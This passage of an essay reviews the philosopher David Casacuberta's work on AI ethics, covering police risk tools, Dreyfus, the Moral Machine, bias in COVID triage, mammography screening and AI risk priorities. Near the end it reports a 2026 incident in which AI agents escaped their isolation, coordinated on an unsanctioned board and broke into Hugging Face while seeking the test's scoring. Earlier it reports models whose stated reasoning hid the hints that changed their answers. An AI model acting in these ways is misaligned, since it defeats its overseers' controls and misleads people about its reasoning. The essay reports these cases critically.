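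This reply defeats the argument as Casacuberta stated it, but part of his complaint still holds. Suspects whom HART rated as high risk could not join Checkpoint, so they were more likely to face prosecution. The police made 3,292 high-risk assessments before they gave up the tool in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly supervised. Kent and colleagues point out that such a tool's ratings are based on what happened on average to people with similar characteristics. Like the single mother whom the bank turned down, a suspect who asked why he was going to court while another man went to Checkpoint would have received an answer about other people. Oswald and colleagues themselves conclude that some decisions matter too much for algorithms to influence them at all.

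### Ethical expertise

Casacuberta drew on Hubert Dreyfus to explain what a judge needs that data do not supply. Dreyfus, an American philosopher who died in 2017, had criticised AI since the 1960s. *Using Dreyfus’ legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes* (Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, 2018), written with the Barcelona design scholar Ariel Guersenzvaig, applies Dreyfus's theory of skill to programs such as COMPAS. The paper appeared in *AI & Society*, online in January 2018 and in print in 2019. In the same journal, Gill (2019), in *From judgment to calculation*, remembered Dreyfus as a founding member of its advisory board.

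Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill such as driving or chess:

1. A novice follows general rules whatever the circumstances.
2. An advanced beginner starts to notice features of the situation and adjusts the rules to them.
3. A competent person has too many rules to follow at once, so they make a plan and attend to what matters for it.
4. A proficient person sees at once what is important, but still works out what to do about it.
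5. An expert simply does what the situation calls for, and analyses it only when it is new or something seems wrong.

They thought ethics develops in the same way. A moral novice never lies, because there is a rule against it, while an expert lies or tells the truth depending on the situation.

Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig amend this account. Chess players usually begin with the rules, but children hear fairy tales and watch cartoons full of treachery and kindness long before anyone defines lying or stealing for them. By the time they learn the rule, they already have a pre-reflective grasp of what it is about, one that comes before deliberate thought. People also rely on this grasp to know when a rule applies and how much it matters. A symbolic program examining COMPAS might detect that black defendants fare worse, but it would also contain the principle of respecting judges' decisions and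 have no way to settle the conflict. A program trained on past cases would just repeat them. On Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig's account, the researchers who investigated COMPAS began with a feeling that something was not right.

That is plausible as a description of how an inquiry starts, but the feeling did not show that COMPAS was unfair. ProPublica needed statistics to make that case, and immediate intuition does not settle the dispute with Northpointe that followed. A greater difficulty is recognising an expert. Chess players can be judged by whether they win, but in ethics Dreyfus falls back on Aristotle's view that only a good person can see what is best. On Dreyfus's account, people learn from satisfaction or regret that other experts share. A bigoted judge surrounded by bigoted colleagues would meet that condition, and his judgements would feel just as immediate.

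The two philosophers did not conclude that an artificial ethical expert was impossible. They thought it would need four things:

- explicit ethical concepts with which it could justify its decisions;
- enough autonomy to make sense of its surroundings, perhaps through a module for artificial emotion, which recalls the Panic Room;
- pattern recognition that captures people's common pre-reflective moral judgements;
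- a way of framing a situation and reframing it from other perspectives.

They saw nothing in the development of AI to rule these out, but did not expect them soon. Until then, they wanted committees of experts and ordinary citizens to examine algorithms, because moral understanding is not limited to specialists. They do not discuss one consequence of their amendment to Dreyfus. If moral understanding begins with thousands of stories and examples, and the rules come later, then machine learning is a better model of it than symbolic AI was.

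### The photograph and the film

Casacuberta's best-known illustration is the 1972 photograph of Kim Phúc, a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook deleted it from a Norwegian writer's account in 2016 and restored it after protests from a newspaper, the Norwegian prime minister and thousands of users. Casacuberta wrote that an algorithm had classified it as possible pornography. He argued that nobody can see why the photograph isn't pornographic without knowing what a war is and how a child feels when fire falls from the sky, and that measuring its similarity to pornographic images would not reveal the reason.

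But it was people who removed the photograph. WAMC's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016) reports that one person flagged the post and another, inside the company, deleted it. Facebook's head of policy said at the time that people had to make such decisions because algorithms could not understand context. Toh's *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (2016) reports that trainers had used this photograph to teach staff what to delete. They knew it was historically important, but it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented to the picture. The company wanted its front-line staff to follow a thick rulebook and use as little discretion as possible.

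The case is therefore weak evidence about machines, but it fits Dreyfus's view very well. Facebook had hired people with a lifetime of moral experience and required them to behave like novices. The case also shows that intuition can support either side, since the girl's lack of consent is a serious concern even to someone who understands war.

A later case fits what Casacuberta had in mind. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian post that showed women's breasts to illustrate the symptoms of breast cancer, although the image included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. The Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions for Instagram's owner, criticised the lack of human oversight.

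His other example is Potter Stewart, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In 1964 Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote "I know it when I see it", and added that the film before the court did not qualify. For Casacuberta, the phrase sums up a kind of knowledge that people have because they share a nature and a culture.

Stewart's opinion is an awkward example for Casacuberta, who also demands reasons from judges. Stewart gave a verdict and admitted that he could not say what it rested on, which is close to what Casacuberta dislikes in a black box. A cinema owner could not have used it to work out which other films were legal to show. In 1973 the court adopted a three-part test for obscenity, which other judges could at least apply and argue about. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig's first requirement, concepts that can justify a decision, suggests how to reconcile immediate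 judgment with the demand for reasons. A judge may grasp a case immediately, as Stewart did, but must then defend that view in terms that others can challenge, which he did not do.

### The trolley problem

Casacuberta also rejected the trolley problem as a model for driverless cars. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. He criticised a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for trying to teach cars ethics this way, which he saw as reducing ethics to a calculation of damages and options. He allowed that the method would be useful but said it would miss the nuances of a human decision. He and Guersenzvaig added that a car should recognise that killing a child is different in kind from damaging a vehicle, instead of comparing the insurance payment with the repair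 bill.

The MIT project was the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in October 2018, after Casacuberta's essay. *The Moral Machine Experiment* reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

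The researchers argued that regulators should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse cars whose behaviour they find immoral. But they did not propose programming cars with the winning answers, and they accepted that regulators may have good grounds to overrule the public. German ethical rules from 2017, for example, forbid choosing between victims by age. Some of the same researchers later defended the trolley problem. A real car will almost never face a choice between two certain deaths. But each time it passes a cyclist, its position in the lane shifts a little risk from one person to another, and over millions of journeys those small choices affect who dies.

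This is a good defence of the question, and it shows that Casacuberta misdescribed the project. The Moral Machine recorded quick, untaught moral reactions and did not calculate damages. He writes in his own paper that an artificial ethical expert would have to learn from such judgements. His criticism applies better to the scenarios, which left out uncertainty and everything that led up to the accident, so visitors could react only to the labels on the figures.

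### Could a machine ever do it?

Dreyfus believed that these human capacities were entirely beyond electronic machines, but Casacuberta calls himself agnostic. He sees no reason in the nature of things or of knowledge why AI should not one day rival human abilities, although in 2018 his intuition was that this was still a long way off.

Gonzalo Génova, who teaches at the Carlos III University of Madrid, commented on the essay in January 2023. He praised it but disagreed about the reason in principle. He wrote that the question is whether a thing designed for a purpose, as AI is, can be free, not whether a material thing can be.

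Génova is right that being made of matter is not the issue, but he infers too quickly what a thing can do from where it comes from. Parents may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child can still refuse. Génova could answer that parents do not design the child's mind. But developers do not write a machine learning program's behaviour line by line either, and a designer's purpose might be to make something that judges for itself. Freedom may also matter more for blame than for judgement. An unfree adviser could give excellent advice, though it would be odd to punish it for bad advice.

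### What newer systems can do

Language models have made part of this dispute testable. Models that accept images can now explain why the napalm photograph is a document of war and not pornography, using statistical learning, the method Casacuberta thought inadequate. This picture is an easy test, because the training data contain decades of writing about it. Less familiar material has been harder. In *VLSU* (2025), Shruti Palaskar and colleagues at Apple tested eleven models on pictures combined with text. The models were more than 90% accurate when the picture or the words alone settled whether the content was safe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when they had to understand the two together. Changing the instructions made one model block far fewer borderline cases, but it also blocked less of the dangerous content.

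In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measures readers' opinions of the advice, and fluent writing can impress readers even when it is wrong. But Dreyfus's account offers no better test than the approval of experienced people, so someone who relies on it cannot easily dismiss the result.

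The reasons models give are less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are old, and later ones may differ, but the experiment shows that a sensible explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

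People do this too. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained their choice by pointing to features of the face they had rejected. If justice required judges to report accurately how they reached their decisions, human courts would often fail too.

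These findings count heavily against Casacuberta's forecast about ability. Systems based on statistical learning now make many of the judgements he thought were beyond them, and "a long way off" now looks wrong. His claim about who owes reasons would hold even if a model wrote better bail decisions than any judge. When Urwin gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in December 2017, she defended HART's obscurity by saying that nobody can know what goes on in a custody officer's mind either. Big Brother Watch replied that officers must explain their decisions and are accountable for them. An officer's explanation may be a poor account of their thinking, but a court can reject it, and the next suspect can demand the same treatment. A police force that adopted a model's explanation would have to defend it in the same way, and the force, not the model, would owe the suspect that defence.

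## 2020 to 2026: data, medicine and the ranking of AI risks

In 2020, COVID-19 left hospitals short of beds and ventilators, and forecasts about people could affect who lived or died. From October 2020 to October 2023, Casacuberta took part in a project on bias in COVID-19 algorithms. His colleague Àngel Puyol led it at the UAB, and the BBVA Foundation funded it. The researchers studied triage programs, which estimate who is in most danger or would gain most from treatment, and contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected.

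### Bias in the pandemic

The team began with a literature review, *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues, 2022), which narrowed 1,054 articles to 20 that discussed bias in these systems. None of the 20 considered gender bias.

In their clearest example, a group pooled patient records from several countries and used machine learning to sort the patients into six types by age, severity and other illnesses. Two of the types came from Chinese data and the other four from Philippine data, so the program had partly sorted patients by who kept their records.

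Contact-tracing apps had simpler faults. They helped only people with a suitable phone, which about 80% of Americans but only 45% of Brazilians had, and a warning was of little use to someone who couldn't afford to stay at home. These are problems of unequal access rather than biased data, since an app that logs nearby phones by Bluetooth doesn't need to learn from examples. Delgado and colleagues admit that they had trouble telling AI from other software. Thirteen of their 20 articles were reviews, so the study records researchers' worries but doesn't measure how often the programs harmed anyone.

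The project's second paper, by de Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, in *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems*, appeared in *Big Data & Society* in June 2023. It adopts a list of five places where bias can enter:

- the training data, if some groups are missing or over-represented;
- the choice of which information the program uses or ignores;
- the calculation, if the statistical method is itself skewed;
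- the setting, if a hospital uses the program on people it was not designed for;
- the interpretation, if a doctor misreads the result.

They argue that developers have neglected the social determinants of health, such as income, housing, education and work. Diabetes, for example, makes COVID-19 more dangerous, so a triage program will probably count it against a patient. But some patients avoid insulin because people around them believe it damages the organs, or because they fear it will interfere with a religious fast. A program that uses only biological data would penalise them for circumstances they did not choose.

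Adding social data could make this worse. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator, and a program gives each a 60% chance of survival based on medical data alone. If the data also showed that one of them was poor and had gone without regular treatment, the program might correctly lower her chance to 50%. A hospital that wanted to save as many lives as possible would then give the ventilator to the other patient.

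The paper contains both sides of this problem but doesn't connect them. De Manuel and colleagues call it vital to include social factors, yet they also give a patient's area of residence as an example of a variable that can make triage unjust. Both can be true if the data serve different purposes. A health service deciding where to send testing teams should know which districts are crowded, but it may have good reason to withhold that information from a program that ranks patients for ventilators. De Manuel and colleagues separate predicting a risk from deciding how much risk is tolerable, and leave the second to ethical, political and cultural values. Deciding what triage is for also depends on those values.

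Their remedies include checklists, technical standards, certificates, software toolkits and ethical guidelines. They warn that yes-or-no checklists oversimplify hard decisions, and they want teams to look for bias from the start of the design process, not only in the finished product. They also want social scientists and ethicists on those teams, and an independent body to review the results as a public version of Casacuberta's ethical auditor. They explain what each tool is for but do not measure whether any of them has made a hospital's decisions fairer.

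### What developers mean by "health"

Casacuberta had already proposed a tool of his own. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, ask developers to write a short document that contains three things:

1. what the team understands by the project's key concepts;
2. how that understanding guided its decisions at each stage;
3. why the team considers those decisions justified.

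Most work on explainable AI instead tries to show how a program reached a particular output. A program that flags a chest X-ray might highlight the part of the image that influenced it most, but a doctor can't learn from this what the developers counted as disease, or why. The three philosophers illustrate the difference with the example of pushing a stranger at a pedestrian crossing. "I had to" explains very little, but "a car was about to hit him" is a reason that an impartial observer could accept. Readers of the document don't have to agree with the team, as long as they can see what its reasons were.

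Their main example is a phone app that records snoring in order to warn people about heart disease and stroke. Its developers must have some idea of health, even if they have never discussed it. One candidate is the theory of the American philosopher Christopher Boorse, who defines health as statistically normal functioning for one's age and sex, with functions understood as contributions to survival and reproduction. Another comes from the capabilities approach, associated with Martha Nussbaum, in which health is a person's real ability to do the basic things that a life with dignity requires. The choice affects every stage of the project:

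| Stage | Health as normal functioning | Health as real abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Detect abnormal snoring and pauses in breathing | Find out what prevents people from living well |
| Collecting data | Medical records, weight, age | Also housing, work, income and personal goals, which are more sensitive |
| Building the model | Easy to measure and test | Hard to turn abilities such as being able to play into numbers |
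| Using it | Warn people outside the normal range | Let citizens help decide which problems matter |

Casacuberta and his co-authors argue that Boorse's definition is less objective than it looks. Whether someone is normal depends on the comparison group, and there is no purely statistical way to choose that group. A 70-year-old heavy smoker may be normal compared with other heavy smokers of that age. People reject that comparison because they already think smoking is bad for health, which is a value judgement.

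This is a good argument about the definition of health, but the table's second column does not follow from it, because what health is and what causes it are separate questions. A follower of Boorse can accept that damp housing and night shifts cause heart disease, and include both in a model. Casacuberta and colleagues also expect a model based on abilities to be less prone to bias, though they concede that nobody has yet specified the abilities well enough to build one.

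An example from American hospitals supports their proposal more strongly. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that chose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict medical costs. Less money is spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the developers had been required to state that they defined health need as future cost, critics could have objected before any hospital bought the program.

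The same exercise would help with "risk", a word that appears in both triage programs and police forecasts. A triage team would have to state whether it meant the risk of dying or of needing intensive care, how many days the risk covered, and who had decided what level was too high. Durham's police would have had to write that "high risk" meant someone was likely to be arrested for a serious offence.

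Casacuberta and his co-authors consider the objection that programmers have no training in philosophy. They reply that they are only asking teams to write down ideas that already guide them. But a team may have had no such idea, and may have used cost because it was in the database, then come up with a respectable reason later. The authors accept that a team's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but answer that a reason invented afterwards can still be a good one. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that software that generates explanations after the event is "fool's gold", because users still can't tell what is happening inside the model. A document written after the event has a similar weakness, unless someone compares it with the data and the target that the team used.

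The EU's AI Act now requires something close to the proposal. Technical documentation for high-risk systems must cover the main design choices, the reasoning and assumptions behind them, and what the system optimises. However, developers prepare this documentation for regulators, while Casacuberta wanted explanations that the public could also understand and evaluate.

### The end of theory

Casacuberta's doubts about a value-free definition of health are part of a wider argument against dataism, the belief that enough data and computation yield objective knowledge without theories or values. He and Guersenzvaig applied this argument to medicine in *La quimera de la objetividad algorítmica* (*The Chimera of Algorithmic Objectivity*, 2022), which discusses the difficulty of using machine learning to reach a notion of health without norms. They then introduced a group of articles on the subject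 in issue 90 of the Spanish philosophy journal *Daimon*.

In *Presentación de la sección sobre Inteligencia artificial, datos y objetividad* (*Introduction to the Section on Artificial Intelligence, Data and Objectivity*), Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2023) mainly criticize "The End of Theory", a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*. Anderson argued that scientists with enough data could stop proposing hypotheses and let computers find the patterns. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta object that this reverses the order that philosophers of science have generally accepted since the 1950s, in which researchers start with a tentative hypothesis, based on theory and earlier data, and then test it. They concede that dataism is a mentality, perhaps an ideology, and not a worked-out theory. Anderson's provocative magazine essay is therefore rather easy to criticize.

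They grant the dataists too much in one of their own examples. They write that a program learns to detect melanoma from huge numbers of photographs without any prior concept of what a melanoma is. But somebody usually has to label the photographs first. Pathologists rely on a theory of cancer when they examine tissue under a microscope and decide which moles were cancerous, so the training data depend on that theory even though the program doesn't contain it.

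Anderson's prediction has had a mixed record since 2008. Google launched Flu Trends that year to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches. By early 2013 its estimate of visits to doctors for flu-like illness was about double the official American figure. There were similar failures during the pandemic. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge examined 62 studies of machine learning programs that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest images, and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as their examples of patients without the disease, so a program could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

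In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating the physics of folding. Two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. In February 2025 the European weather centre in Reading began issuing forecasts from a machine learning model that beat the centre's physics-based model on many measures.

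Both successes relied on theory. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. It also draws on evolutionary theory by comparing related proteins from different species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together. The weather model learned from a record of past weather in which a physics model had filled the gaps between observations.

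Anderson was right that a program can predict a process well without anyone writing the laws of that process into it. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta rightly reply that the results are still not free of theory or values, because people chose, measured and labelled the data. But they present theory-free prediction as an illusion to expose and do not discuss AlphaFold, which was already three years old. The argument against dataism is stronger in courts and hospitals than in laboratories, because a scientist who needs the shape of a protein may not mind a result without an explanation, while a defendant or a patient who is refused treatment has more reason to.

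### Radiologists with and without machines

Medicine has remained Casacuberta's main field. He belongs to an ethics working group at BioInformatics Barcelona, according to EINA, and has taught the ethics of AI to managers of Spanish hospitals and public health services. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists a four-page article from April 2025 in a journal for breast specialists, *Ética y filosofía de la inteligencia artificial aplicada a la enfermedad mamaria* (*Ethics and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Breast Disease*).

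Casacuberta had described the central choice in this field in his *TELOS* essay. He wrote that programs could already find tumours in X-rays more reliably than people, so a health service could either dismiss its radiologists, for a doubtful saving, or give them the programs. The programs would relieve them of routine checking and let them spend the time on research and better ways of detecting cancer. He called this a political rather than a technological decision.

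A large Swedish trial called MASAI has since tested a version of the second option. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the images that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The team published these results in 2025 and 2026:

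| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |

Radiologists with the program found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. The last row matters because screening is supposed to find dangerous tumours before they cause symptoms. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the new method was not appreciably worse.

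This falls between Casacuberta's two options. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, but for most women the program replaced the second reader. The trial cannot show what a hospital would do with the time saved. Managers could use it to do research, shorten waiting lists or employ fewer radiologists, so he was right that the technology leaves the political decision open. His questions about bias also remain, because the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity and used only one AI program and one make of mammography machine.

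Giving doctors AI tools may have a drawback that Casacuberta did not consider. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish specialists who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the specialists worked without it, they found growths in 22% of colonoscopies, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain the drop. But if doctors do lose skill this way, they become less able to catch the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the main reason to keep doctors involved.

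### Which risks come first

Casacuberta ranks unjust decisions first among AI risks. In *TELOS* he wrote that it would be irresponsible to develop "strong" AI, equal or superior to human intelligence, without clear ethical controls. He thought it even more irresponsible to fill books and screens with that possibility while present problems attracted much less interest. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta go further in *Daimon*, giving existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an example of an apocalyptic discourse centred on pseudo-problems that have no impact today.

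Casacuberta argues that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from real ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not rule out that these risks compete for research money or legislators' time.

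He also argues that most of AI's ethical problems are unpredictable. Almost nobody in 2005 imagined that social networks would be used for political manipulation. He therefore prefers to work on problems that have already appeared, and to wait until new ones begin to make sense before developing methods for them. This is sensible when people can repair the damage, as when a bank reconsiders a loan, but it is a poor policy for harms that are hard to reverse. He doesn't always follow it himself. In the same essay he warned of courts training new programs on the decisions of old ones, although no court had yet done so.

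An incident in July 2026 makes the word "pseudo-problem" hard to defend. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

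Biased data did not cause the break-in, and an auditor comparing error rates between groups would not have found it. The agents did not need to be conscious, or better than people at everything, for it to happen. Systems that escape the limits people set for them are a central part of the case for existential risk, and such systems now do damage. The break-in does not show that AI will destroy humanity, and it could reasonably be classified as a security failure at one company. METR could investigate within weeks because its staff had spent years testing models for dangerous abilities, when the danger was still largely hypothetical. Under Casacuberta's policy of waiting, that work would have started later.

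Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a better defence of his priorities in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. They want to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This supports Casacuberta's emphasis on courts, hospitals and public oversight. Unlike him, they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. A regulator with access to a company's systems and the power to stop their use could act on either a biased triage program or agents that break out of a test. But a specialist in discrimination may know nothing about containing agents, so the ranking of risks still matters when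 governments decide whom to hire.

Casacuberta's later work gives these subjects more room. In 2023 he wrote an editorial for the magazine *Mosaic* titled "Just a little bit of history repeating". Since September 2024 he has worked on two projects that run until the end of 2028, one led by Puyol on the politics and ethics of public health and one led by Vallverdú on the philosophical uses and limits of generative AI. The outline of his 2026/27 course at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, includes the singularity, value alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want) and the question "Will AI replace classical science?" Students can read Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, alongside critics of the industry such as Kate Crawford. The outline shows what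 he thinks students should discuss rather than what he believes, and neither it nor the project descriptions revise the ranking he gave in *TELOS* and *Daimon*.
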